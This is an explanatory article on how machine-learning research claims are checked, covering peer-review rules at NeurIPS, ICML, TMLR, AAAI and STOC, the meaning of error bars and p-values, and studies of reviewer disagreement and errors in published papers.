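# Verification standards in AI research: proofs, statistical tests and their limits for learned systems

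## How a claim about a learned system is checked before publication

Most of today's artificial intelligence consists of learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Researchers in machine learning, the field behind these systems, report their results in papers, which other researchers review before a conference or journal accepts them. A paper may support its claims with mathematical proofs, experiments or both. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, place the field at the intersection of formal science and practical engineering, and attribute some of its problems with evidence to these mixed origins. People trained to prove things about abstract methods, people trained to make products work, and statisticians all ask different questions about an experiment.

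### Conferences, journals and the route to acceptance

Unlike most sciences, computing publishes its main work at peer-reviewed conferences rather than in journals. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), written for the Computing Research Association (CRA), describes conferences as equal to journals in standing or higher. CRA's 1999 memo *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* gives reasons for the preference. A conference paper reached print in about seven months, compared with one to two years for a journal article. Researchers presented it in front of their peers, and it received four or five reviews, while a journal paper received two or three. The memo also lists drawbacks of conferences, which imposed tight page limits and left little time for polishing. It adds that theorists were more likely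 than experimenters to expand their conference papers into journal articles.

Researchers still publish in journals, several of which accept papers all year round. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's largest meetings, gave 88 papers from three of these journals a slot at its December conference (NeurIPS, 2026). Another of the largest, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), received 24,661 submissions to its main track and accepted 6,552, a little over a quarter (ICML, 2026).

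The NeurIPS (2026) handbook describes how the conference reviews papers. Authors submit an anonymous document with up to nine pages of main text and put proofs and experimental details in appendices. Reviewers, many of whom have also submitted papers, bid for the papers they want to review, and the organisers use the bids to assign them. Each reviewer writes an assessment and gives an overall score from 1 to 6. An area chair, usually a more experienced researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then writes a first "meta-review" telling the authors which objections matter most. The authors reply in writing but may not revise the paper yet. After a discussion, the area chair proposes a decision and reviews it with a senior area chair, who then discusses it with the program chairs who head the conference.

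NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgement in weighing reviews largely determines the conference program. Its examples of critical concerns include a possibly incorrect proof and a missing baseline, meaning that a paper doesn't compare its method with an established one that it ought to beat. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), some area chairs won acceptance for papers that reviewers disliked, while other papers with high ratings were rejected because an area chair found a serious flaw that the reviewers had missed. The program chairs also admit that growth has made the process noisier. Submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, so the conference had to recruit more first-time area chairs and sometimes lacked reviewers who knew a new topic well.

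ICML (2026) asks its reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims, whether proofs are correct and rest on reasonable assumptions, and whether the experiments are well designed. Reviewers have little time to answer these questions. ICML (2026) aimed to give each of them five or six papers, and the reviewing period lasted four weeks. Reviewers must have at least as much research experience as a second-year graduate student and two published papers as a primary author. They can rate their confidence in an assessment as three out of five, or "fairly confident", which, as the form defines it, may mean that they did not check the mathematics carefully. At NeurIPS, reviewers need not open the supplementary material, which is where authors put their code. Acceptance therefore shows that a handful of informed readers found the paper convincing, but not that anyone repeated the experiments.

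### Four kinds of claim

In an invented example, researchers write a paper about a coding assistant, a learned system that writes programs on request. They report that their new training method raises the assistant's success rate from 31% to 33% on 500 programming tasks. They also include a convergence theorem, which states that training with this method eventually stabilizes. In the conclusion, they call the assistant reliable.

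The convergence theorem is a claim about an algorithm, supported by a proof that its conclusion follows from stated assumptions. These might be that the training error changes smoothly as the system's internal numbers change, and that each training step is small enough. If the proof has no gap, the conclusion holds wherever the assumptions hold, and no experiment is needed. If a real network breaks the smoothness assumption, the theorem is still true but doesn't cover that network. Herrmann and colleagues observe that proofs in the field very often need strongly simplifying assumptions, and that the software researchers run is usually more complex than the algorithm on paper. Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the trained system is useful, since training can converge on an assistant that writes bad code.

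The step from 31% to 33% is a comparison of two methods on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The computer scientist Fred Brooks, quoted in the CRA memo, pointed out that anyone can create something new in a field that, like computing, builds its own objects of study, so a researcher has to show that the creation is better. To support the comparison, the team would have to test both methods on the same tasks and put as much effort into tuning the old method as the new one. They would also have to train each version several times and show that the gap is larger than luck would explain. Herrmann and colleagues argue that researchers often fall short of this. Most comparisons appear in the paper that introduces a new method, and they usually favour it, partly because its inventors know it better than the competing methods. In studies of methods for predicting patient survival,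 almost any method could come out at almost any rank, depending on the choice of datasets, performance measure and way of averaging.

Each run of a training method produces one particular model, a fixed set of numbers called weights that can be stored in a file. The statement that this model solved 165 of the 500 tasks is a claim about the model alone. Anyone with the file can check it by running the tasks again, though the count may shift slightly if the model picks its words partly at random. A more ambitious claim about the model would be that, given any request below a certain length, it never writes a program that deletes files outside the user's project folder. Establishing this requires a proof about these particular weights, because a few hundred successful trials cannot show that it never happens. A large number of trials could be enough for the weaker claim that such programs are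 rare.

The remaining claim, that the assistant is "reliable", is about deployment, meaning use by real users outside the researchers' own tests. The word seems odd for an assistant that failed 335 of 500 tasks, but the team may mean something narrower, for instance that it seldom breaks code that already works. To support the claim, they would first have to define a failure, say how many failures are tolerable and specify whose requests they mean. Then they would need evidence from requests like the ones those users make, ideally including records of the assistant in use. The benchmark score provides some of this evidence if the 500 tasks resemble the users' work, but the theorem provides none.

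### What 31% and 33% can tell a reader

The benchmark score means little unless the 500 tasks are a held-out test set, which the team kept out of training and used only to measure the result. An assistant trained on the solutions could score well by reproducing them. A team that tries many variants of a method on the test set and keeps the best one creates a milder version of this problem, because part of that variant's lead is luck.

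Training itself involves chance, because the weights usually start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so a different seed gives a different model and usually a different score. If the team trained each version once, they have compared two models and can say little about the two methods. Four more runs of the new method might score 30%, 32%, 31% and 34%, and four more runs of the old one might score in the same range. Herrmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which random seeds helped make established results hard to reproduce in deep reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error.

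The result also depends on which tasks happened to be chosen, and another 500 of the same kind would have given a slightly different percentage. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, often 95%. The usual 95% interval is about 29% to 37% for 165 successes in 500 tasks, and about 27% to 35% for 155 successes. The two ranges overlap heavily, and neither includes the additional uncertainty from the random seed.

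Researchers call a result statistically significant if it would be unlikely, usually under 5%, were there no real difference. The number they compare with the 5% is the p-value. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which sets out the position of the American Statistical Association, define it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose the old and new assistants were equally good, and the team tested each on its own separate set of 500 tasks. A gap of two points or more, in one direction or the other, would then turn up about half the time. The p-value is about 0.5, and the improvement is nowhere near significant. (A test that matches the two assistants task by task on the same 500 can give a different figure.)

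A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as on the size of the effect, so Wasserstein and Lazar reject the common reading of significance as a measure of how large an effect is. With 50,000 tasks instead of 500, the same rise from 31% to 33% would be overwhelmingly significant, though no larger. A rise from 30% to 40% on only 50 tasks has a p-value of about 0.3, although a gain of that size, if real, would matter far more to a user.

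The other common mistake is to treat a p-value of 0.05 as a 95% chance that the claim is true. The calculation assumes that there is no difference, so it cannot give the probability that there is one. Suppose a laboratory tests 200 changes to its training method, of which 20 help, and its experiments detect 16 of those 20. About 9 of the 180 useless changes will also pass the 5% threshold, so about 9 of the 25 significant results, more than a third, will be false.

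### Why nobody can simply read the answer off the system

With ordinary software, a programmer can, at least in principle, establish what a program will do by reasoning about its code. A specification is an exact statement of the property the program should have. For a program that sorts a list of names, the specification is that the output contains the same names as the input, in alphabetical order. A programmer can go through the code line by line and argue that it meets this specification for every list, including lists nobody has tried. Few large programs are checked this way, and large programs have plenty of bugs. Still, somebody wrote each line for a purpose, and when the program fails, a programmer can usually find the line responsible.

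Nobody wrote a full specification for the coding assistant. The team had example requests with good answers, a score to improve, and a procedure that adjusted the weights until the score went up. "Write the program the user wants" is not an exact statement, and an exact substitute, such as passing a list of automatic tests, captures only part of what users want. People also can't learn much by reading the weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can calculate the model's response to a given request, but a modern assistant has billions of unlabelled weights, and a person cannot tell from reading them how the model handles requests that nobody has run. Researchers can prove some narrow, exactly stated properties of some networks, but "reliable" is far from being such a property.

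The team has to generalize from the tasks they tested to the requests they did not, which requires an assumption about how similar the two are. Herrmann and colleagues find it unclear in what sense results on one collection of real datasets carry over to another. They also point to underspecification, a common condition in deep learning in which the training data and the test score do not determine which of many differently behaving models a training run will produce. Two of the team's runs could both score 33% but differ widely on requests written in Portuguese, and the benchmark would not detect the difference if all 500 tasks are in English.

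## What conferences and journals require

The main machine learning venues, NeurIPS, ICML and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), ask for evidence that fits a paper's claims. They don't require every paper to contain a proof or a statistically significant result. Authors have to prove any theorem they state and support any claim that their method beats an older one, usually with experiments. These venues don't set a maximum p-value or a minimum number of training runs for reviewers to enforce.

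### How the standard varies with the type of paper

Authors who submit to the main track of NeurIPS choose one of five "contribution types": General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results. NeurIPS (2026) has reviewers use the same form to score every type on quality, clarity, significance and originality, but advises them to interpret these words differently for each type. Neither authors nor reviewers can change the type after submission.

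Most papers fall under the General category. NeurIPS judges their quality by whether the claims are well supported. That support can be, for example, theoretical analysis or experimental results, and a paper doesn't need both.

For a Theory paper, quality means above all that the proofs are correct. NeurIPS expects reviewers to examine the core arguments closely enough to be highly confident in the results, but not to verify every line. Reviewers shouldn't penalise a Theory paper for lacking experiments, and a new algorithm need not outperform the best applied methods. The team with the coding assistant could therefore submit its convergence theorem without the 500 programming tasks. Reviewers judge assumptions less strictly than proofs, weighing them against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. An assumption that no real network satisfies may well pass if earlier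 theorems also relied on it.

A Use-Inspired paper must start from a practical problem that people outside the conference already had. Reviewers should expect unusual datasets and look for comparisons with the methods commonly used in that line of work, including those that involve no machine learning. These criteria bring a paper closer to deployment than the others do, but they require a design that suits the intended use, not results from actual users.

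The Concept & Feasibility type is for highly novel ideas that are too large for one paper to validate. A team might, for instance, test a new way of training coding assistants on small models and argue that it could change how companies train large ones. In its handbook, NeurIPS describes a high-risk, high-reward idea with "preliminary results", but in its reviewing guidelines it requires the ideas to be "strongly supported" by some combination of experiments, analysis and conceptual argument. It contrasts these papers with submissions to workshops, the smaller and less formal meetings attached to a conference, where partial support is enough. Reviewers apply the guidelines, so authors would be unwise to rely on the word "preliminary". NeurIPS probably means that the promise of the idea may go well beyond the experiments, but that authors still need proper evidence for whatever they say they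 have shown.

Negative Results papers report that something does not work or cannot be done. The authors have to explain the failure through careful experiments, proofs or both, not just report that an experiment turned out badly, and the result has to contradict something widely believed in the field. NeurIPS gives the example that a linear classifier, which divides two groups of data with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, cannot reproduce a curved boundary. This result is important and can be proved rigorously, but it would fail on originality because it would surprise nobody.

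### The NeurIPS checklist

Authors also complete a checklist, which has 16 questions in the NeurIPS (2026) template. They answer each with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a justification of one or two sentences. Several questions concern ethics, licences and the treatment of human participants. The questions about claims, proofs and statistics give the most detail on what NeurIPS expects of evidence.

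On claims, authors have to say whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. The claims should match the results and also reflect how far the authors can expect them to hold in other settings. A more ambitious goal may appear as motivation, provided that the authors make clear they have not reached it. The coding-assistant team could write that they hope to see reliable assistants one day, but not that they have built one. (In the invented example they put the word "reliable" in the conclusion, which this question doesn't mention, though a reviewer could still object to it.)

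In a related question about limitations, NeurIPS asks authors to discuss what affects their system's performance, such as dim light for face recognition or technical jargon for speech-to-text. It also encourages them to reflect on the scope of their claims if they tested on only a few datasets or ran only a few trials. This discussion is useful to readers considering deployment, but authors can answer "yes" after discussing dim light without testing their system in it.

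NeurIPS asks whether a paper gives the full set of assumptions and "a complete (and correct) proof" for each theoretical result. Every theorem must state its assumptions or refer to them. The proof may go in an appendix, preferably with a short sketch in the main text to convey the idea. If the main text contains only an informal proof, the appendix should include a formal one, meaning a proof written out in full, though not necessarily checked by a program such as Lean.

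Authors can put proofs in an appendix, but reviewers may not read them. In the same template, NeurIPS tells authors to think of the appendix as "optional reading" for reviewers and warns them not to put critical experiments there. The main text is limited to nine pages, so a long proof often has to go in the appendix. Reviewers of a Theory paper are supposed to examine the core arguments wherever they are, but reviewers of a General paper that contains a theorem have no equally explicit instruction. An author's "yes" may then be the only statement on record that the later steps of the proof are right.

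NeurIPS asks authors whether their paper reports suitable and correctly defined error bars, or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Authors may answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind their main claims. NeurIPS then asks them to explain what the error bars represent, how they calculated them and what they assumed.

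In the coding assistant example, suppose that five training runs of the new method score 33%, 30%, 32%, 31% and 34%, for an average of 32%. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the runs scatter, is about 1.6 points. The standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is, equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, or about 0.7 points. A paper could report either "32 ± 1.6" or "32 ± 0.7" for the same five runs. A reader who mistook the 0.7 for a standard deviation would think that training was much more stable than it is.

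NeurIPS asks authors to state whether their error bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. They may draw bars of one standard deviation or standard error ("1-sigma" bars) if they label them as such. Two-sigma bars are twice as long and correspond to roughly a 95% range if the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If authors haven't checked that the errors are normally distributed, NeurIPS prefers that they call the bars 2-sigma rather than a 96% confidence interval. NeurIPS also warns against bars that extend to impossible values. For example, if a system has a 1% error rate, a bar extending two percentage points on either side would reach minus 1%.

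### How the error-bar question grew

In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist, and in 2020 it required statements about the wider effects of research. The program chairs combined and extended these into one paper checklist in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they wrote about it. The chairs wanted to minimize the burden on authors. They framed most questions around transparency, such as whether a paper described its limitations or included its code, and made written justifications optional.

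The one-line question about statistics asked whether authors had reported error bars, for example with respect to the random seed after several runs. NeurIPS (2022) kept this wording and added a sentence of guidance saying that confidence intervals and significance tests also counted. In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) reports that the question expanded in 2023 to cover "other information about the statistical significance of your experiments". Recht quotes the successive versions and regards the development as the spread of arbitrary rules.

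The long guidance on standard errors, normal distributions and impossible values arrived in 2024. That year's template, still available on the scientific writing website Overleaf, contains nearly the same text as the 2026 one. By 2024, authors also had to justify every answer, including "NA". The completed checklist appeared with the published paper, whereas in 2021 the chairs had only encouraged authors to include it. A paper submitted without a checklist faced desk rejection, which means the organisers reject it without sending it to reviewers.

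Recht put the checklist at 3,800 words in 2025, twice the length of the original. The added length is in the guidance rather than in new questions, since the 2022 version already had 18. The theory questions also changed slightly. In 2022 authors had to say whether they had stated all assumptions and included complete proofs, and the word "correct" was added to the proof question later.

### What follows if an author answers "no"

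NeurIPS does not review papers submitted without its checklist, but it states that answering "no" to a question is generally not grounds for rejection if the author gives a proper reason. Its example of an acceptable reason is that error bars would have taken too much computation. Training a large model can take a great deal of computation, and training it five times to measure the effect of the random seed takes five times as much.

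NeurIPS warns that reviewers will not look kindly on an answer of "no" or "N/A" to the question of whether the claims match the paper, or on a "no" to the question of whether readers have enough information to reproduce the main experiments. It gives no such warning for error bars or proofs, but a paper about a theorem is still unlikely to score well if its author admits that the proof is incomplete.

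Reviewers treat the checklist as one factor among several. On the NeurIPS review form, a score of 2 out of 6, a rejection, suits a paper with technical flaws, weak evaluation or inadequate reproducibility. A paper whose only fault is "limited evaluation" can still get a 4, a borderline acceptance, if its strengths outweigh that fault. The importance of a missing error bar therefore depends on the reviewer. One reviewer of the coding assistant paper might decide that a two-point gain from a single run is too small to believe and reject the paper, whatever justification the team gave. Another might ask for more runs. The team could report new results in its written reply, but NeurIPS bases the decision on the original submission and asks area chairs to steer authors away from unreasonable requests for extra experiments.

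NeurIPS instructs reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations. It also tells authors that it would be worse for a reviewer to discover an undisclosed limitation than for them to disclose it themselves.

### When authors must release their code

NeurIPS requires some reasonable way for other researchers to reproduce or verify a result, but reviewers cannot reject a paper simply because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution. A detailed description of a new algorithm may be enough. For a large language model, authors may offer access to the model, which can be limited to registered users. In 2022 the guidance listed "no because the code is proprietary" as an acceptable answer. Recht attributes this leniency to the large share of papers that come from private companies.

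The rules are stricter in the separate track for evaluations and datasets. If a paper's main contribution is a tool for others to run, such as a benchmarking platform, NeurIPS (2026) requires code at submission and tells reviewers to reject the paper without it unless the omission is convincingly justified. Analytical or methodological papers may omit code but must explain why, and reviewers then judge whether they can assess the claims without it. New datasets need a machine-readable description in the Croissant format. The organisers desk-rejected submissions that clearly failed to provide one.

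Papers in this track also need a different kind of support from those in the main track. Researchers who submit a dataset should state which claims about learned systems it can support, under what assumptions, and with what limits. Reviewers consider how rigorously the tasks in a new benchmark were chosen and whether another team could rerun it. For a new performance measure, they assess whether it is statistically sound. None of these papers has to show that one method beats another.

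### ICML, TMLR and AAAI

ICML leaves more to the reviewer's judgement. It notes that checking a paper's claims, for example by asking whether the experiments test the hypotheses, often takes up most of the reviewing time. Reviewers score soundness from 1 to 4 and must justify a rating of "fair" or "poor". They score impact separately, so the standard of evidence is the same for modest and exciting papers.

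The instructions to area chairs have the same emphasis. ICML (2026) says they should accept papers that are technically sound, well written, not redundant with earlier research, and useful to at least some of the community. It asks them to give specific arguments rather than write that a paper "does not pass the bar for ICML". ICML (2023) also had paper guidelines, a list of detailed questions adapted from the NeurIPS checklist, and told reviewers to treat them as a factor.

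TMLR is the most explicit about matching evidence to claims. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, editors and reviewers ask whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings and could understand them from the paper. If the claims go further than the evidence, authors can run more experiments or claim less. The coding-assistant team, for example, could train each version ten times to see whether the improvement holds, or keep their current results and write that the new method scored 33% against 31% in one run each, a difference that chance could easily explain.

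The smaller claim would meet TMLR's criterion on evidence but might fail the one on interest, which TMLR deliberately makes easy to meet. Reviewers who are unsure should assume that somebody will be interested, and they may not reject a paper because its method isn't novel or doesn't achieve the best score on a benchmark. TMLR gives the example of a student report that merely re-runs a published paper's experiments, which would teach the student something but probably not other readers. A systematic study of when the published method works and fails could qualify.

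The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) comes closest to requiring significance tests. AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist* for its 2023 meeting required authors to say whether they had judged any improvement or decrease in performance with appropriate statistical tests. It mentions the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods across several datasets by ranking the differences between their scores. Authors also had to say whether they had stated the number of runs behind each result and reported variation as well as averages. But they could answer "partial" or "no" to the question about tests, so the checklist itself required them to disclose what they had done but did not require a significant result.

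### Publishing with neither a proof nor a significant result

A paper with no theorem and no significant difference can be published in several ways. The NeurIPS question about statistics is about reporting, so the coding-assistant team can truthfully answer "yes" if they give correct error bars for both methods, even if the bars overlap almost completely. With that much overlap, they have to change any sentence that says the new method is better. A benchmark or a software tool can be a contribution without any comparison of methods. ICML also has a track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field, such as that researchers should stop using a popular measure. ICML asks whether reasoning or evidence supports the position, tells reviewers not to comment on whether they agree with it, and requires a section that addresses credible opposing views.

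A paper's main contribution can also be a null result. A team that showed a widely used training method gives no benefit could submit the finding to NeurIPS under Negative Results. The team would need much stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.5 on 500 tasks, because a test that small could easily miss a real improvement of two points.

The belief in a "proof or significance" rule has some basis in how reviewers behave. Many papers propose a new method, and the natural claim is that it works better than earlier ones. Reviewers will want convincing evidence for that claim, and both NeurIPS and ICML mention weak or limited evaluation in their descriptions of low scores. A paper with neither a theorem about its method nor a clear advantage in experiments may have little else that would interest readers.

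### STOC 2027 and papers that their authors do not understand

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has a stricter rule on proofs. Most of its papers present mathematical results about algorithms or the limits of computation. Its 2027 call for papers requires proofs that allow the main mathematical claims to be fully verified, and it sets no page limit, so authors can write out every step. However, reviewers only have to read the abstract and the first twelve pages, and the rest is read at the committee's discretion, so STOC does not guarantee that anyone will verify the proofs in full.

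For 2027 the STOC committee added experimental rules in response to AI. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares about it. The committee worried about too many submissions to discuss properly, a growing number of mediocre ones, and talks whose speakers could not answer basic questions. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or many more without new rules. Submissions had already risen at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning, from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

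Each person may be an author on at most five submissions to STOC 2027. Submissions include authors' names, reversing a 2023 move to anonymous submissions, and are public from the start. The committee hopes this will discourage rushed drafts. It also means reviewers can use language models to check a paper without breaching confidentiality. Authors may use these tools too, but must disclose any substantial use.

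Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors don't upload the video by 16 November 2026. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video may not correct an error or supply a missing proof, and reviewers don't have to watch it. But they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. This is hard to reconcile with the call for papers, which says the written submission remains the primary object of review.

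*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, raises a similar worry about authors who are not native English speakers. The post accepts that the video checks whether at least one author understands the paper and makes it less convenient to generate papers from a few prompts. It also suggests that the limit of five could hurt students whose supervisor has many other projects. It further suggests that some researchers will hold papers back, because others can extend a preliminary result first once it is public.

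The limit did not keep the total within the expected range. The public list of STOC submissions showed 1,665 papers in early November, before the deadline for videos, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years. The committee has 99 members, so each would have nearly 17 papers to read even if every paper had only one reader. This count does not show how many papers would have arrived without the rules. The video requirement tests whether an author can explain a proof, which is different from whether the proof is correct. An author may understand a proof and still overlook a mistake in it, and a proof found by an AI system may be correct even if the person who submitted it cannot explain why.

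The table compares the rules of these venues.

| Venue | Proof rule | Statistics rule | Code rule | Consequence of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Full assumptions and a complete, correct proof for each theoretical result | Error bars or similar information for the main experiments, with an explanation of how the authors calculated them | Encouraged; required only if central to the contribution | No checklist: rejection without review. A justified "no": generally not grounds for rejection, but reviewers may lower the score |
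| NeurIPS 2026, evaluations and datasets track | Empirical, analytical or conceptual support for claims | Reviewers assess the statistical soundness of new evaluation methods | Mandatory for reusable tools; other authors must justify withholding it | Tool without code: rejection unless the justification is convincing |
| ICML 2026, main track | Correct proofs based on reasonable assumptions | Well-designed experiments; no set test or threshold | No fixed rule in the reviewer instructions; reproducibility affects the overall score | Low soundness score, which the reviewer must justify |
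| TMLR | Accurate and convincing evidence for every claim | Same as for proofs | No separate rule in the acceptance criteria | Authors add evidence or reduce the claim; otherwise rejection |
| STOC 2027 | Proofs that allow full verification of the main mathematical claims | Rarely relevant to mathematical papers | Rarely relevant to mathematical papers | Very unclear writing: possible rejection without review. No video: the paper counts as withdrawn |

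## How well published papers meet the requirements

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for what reviewers miss by running an automatic checker on 2,500 papers that had passed review: 1,600 from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from TMLR. They sampled the papers at random and evenly across years, starting in 2018 for ICLR, 2021 for NeurIPS and 2022 for TMLR.

### Mistakes in formulas, tables and text

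The checker uses GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. One copy looks for objective mistakes, such as a wrong calculation, an invalid step in a proof or a table that contradicts the text. A second copy rechecks each suspected mistake, discards false alarms and marks the mistakes that may be substantive. Bianchi and colleagues told both copies to ignore matters of judgement, including novelty, writing quality and the design of experiments, so the checker doesn't flag a weak baseline or a single training run.

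It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR, and from 5.0 in 2022–23 to 5.5 in 2025 at TMLR. Slightly more than half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics. It flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 23.8% of papers at ICLR, 30.8% at NeurIPS and 36.0% at TMLR.

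Longer papers have more room for mistakes, and NeurIPS only began requiring appendices in the same file as the main text in 2024–25. To check whether the added length explained the rise, Bianchi and colleagues repeated the NeurIPS analysis on the first ten pages of each paper. The average number of mistakes still went up, as did the share of papers with a potentially substantive one. The team did not correct for length when comparing venues, so the higher figure for TMLR doesn't show that its reviewers are less careful.

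The reliability of these counts depends on the checker's precision (the share of flagged mistakes that are real) and recall (the share of real mistakes that it flags). To measure precision, the researchers randomly picked 60 papers with at least one potentially substantive flag, divided them among themselves and examined all 316 flags. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. False alarms typically came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, so the checker flagged a correct formula as wrong.

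Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in a published paper, so the researchers planted mistakes in five papers they had co-written. They made three altered copies of each paper, with six mistakes per copy and 90 mistakes in all, and ran the checker three times on every copy. It found 60% of the planted mistakes overall, including 67% of those in mathematics and 54% of the wrong cross-references.

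If 83.2% of the 4.66 flags per paper are real, and the tool finds 60% of all mistakes, the average paper has 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or about 6.5, mistakes. The true number could be quite different. The 60% was measured on planted mistakes, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the 83.2% comes from researchers judging their own tool on papers that already had a serious flag.

Most of these mistakes do not overturn a paper. Even in the 60 papers with a serious flag, the human reviewers rated only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive. In a typical minor mistake, a robotics paper gave 500 optimization steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. Another paper's proof used an equals sign instead of "less than or equal to", and the theorem was correct once the sign was changed. Bianchi and colleagues also count a mistake as substantive if it could seriously confuse a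 typical reader, such as one paper's hundredfold overstatement of a dataset's size. Some mistakes do far more damage, such as an invalid step that undermined three of the four main theoretical results in an ICLR 2020 paper.

The checker and the human reviewers often disagreed about severity. Among the confirmed mistakes, the checker rated 76 as substantive and the humans rated 86, but only 62 were in both groups. The percentages for the three venues are therefore approximate.

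### Missing evidence that a method works

A paper can have correct formulas and tables and still lack the evidence it needs. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, looked for such gaps in papers from the 2017 NeurIPS conference, then called NIPS. From 679 abstracts, they selected 121 papers that introduced a new method for supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. Two of the three researchers read each paper independently, and the third read it if they disagreed.

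One review checked whether each paper contained all the parts of an argument that its method was useful, but not whether the statistics were right. All but one of the papers tested the method on real data. Only 55% compared it with the best existing method, and 9% compared it with an uninformed baseline, roughly equivalent to guessing. Confidence intervals appeared in 32% of the papers, but none explained how they were calculated. Only four papers, or 3%, made a formal comparison, such as a significance test.

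Király and colleagues conclude that "at best 2" of the papers fully argued that their method was effective. Both papers gave confidence intervals and a formal comparison, but according to the review's own results, neither included an uninformed baseline.

This standard is strict, and a paper that fails it can still reach a true conclusion. A method that clearly beats a good established one is probably better than guessing, even if nobody tested that directly. Király and colleagues reply that both methods could be worse than guessing. That is a serious possibility when outcomes are barely predictable, but it is unlikely when established methods are usually right. The reviewers often disagreed about whether a paper had included the best existing method, so the 55% is less certain than the figure for confidence intervals.

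The gaps existed before 2017. Király and colleagues cite Janez Demšar's review of ICML papers from 1999 to 2003, in which 19% to 48% of papers, depending on the year, reported confidence intervals or something similar. Both reviews predate the NeurIPS checklist, so they don't show how well authors comply with its current question about error bars.

### Giving the same paper to two committees

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers tested how much acceptance depends on who reviews a paper by giving about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports the second. The two experiments had very similar results, although the conference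 had grown enormously in between.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Both rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other also accepted | About 51% | About 49% |

The committees agreed on 74% of the papers, mostly because both rejected so many. Among the papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only about half, so if NeurIPS had rerun its review process with different people, about half of the accepted papers would have changed. The committees still did better than chance. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that two committees accepting 23.5% of papers at random would agree on 64% of all papers. Each would accept only 23.5% of the other's choices.

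To explain the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence analysed about 6,000 review scores from 2014. They split each score into a part common to everyone who reviewed the paper, a part for the reviewer's general leniency, and a part for the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, the common part had a variance (a measure of spread) of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so personal opinion made up about half of the remaining variation. Cortes and Lawrence consider this unsurprising, since reviewers judge novelty as well as rigour.

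According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), these are still the only two experiments that directly measure the effect of changing the reviewers. Huang instead estimated this effect from the public scores of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, by simulating two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the years. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it overestimated the committees' consistency.

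Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found a decline in the scores that reviewers give before any discussion. In their simulations, a second set of reviewers would again accept 56% of the accepted papers in 2023 and 47% in 2027, compared with 32% under random selection. More than half of the fall came in the final year, when papers had about three reviews each instead of about four and the rating scale went from six levels to four. In the model, these changes lowered the rate more than the growing difficulty of telling papers apart did. Huang used scores from after the discussion, in which Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend up to 2025, so the two studies are compatible.

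### What disagreement says about correctness

If every paper in the 2021 experiment deserved one particular decision, then one of the committees was wrong about each of the 203 papers on which they disagreed. At least 203 of the 1,764 decisions, or 11.5%, were therefore wrong. The experiment doesn't show how many more were wrong, because both committees could have been wrong about the other 679 papers. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but not correct.

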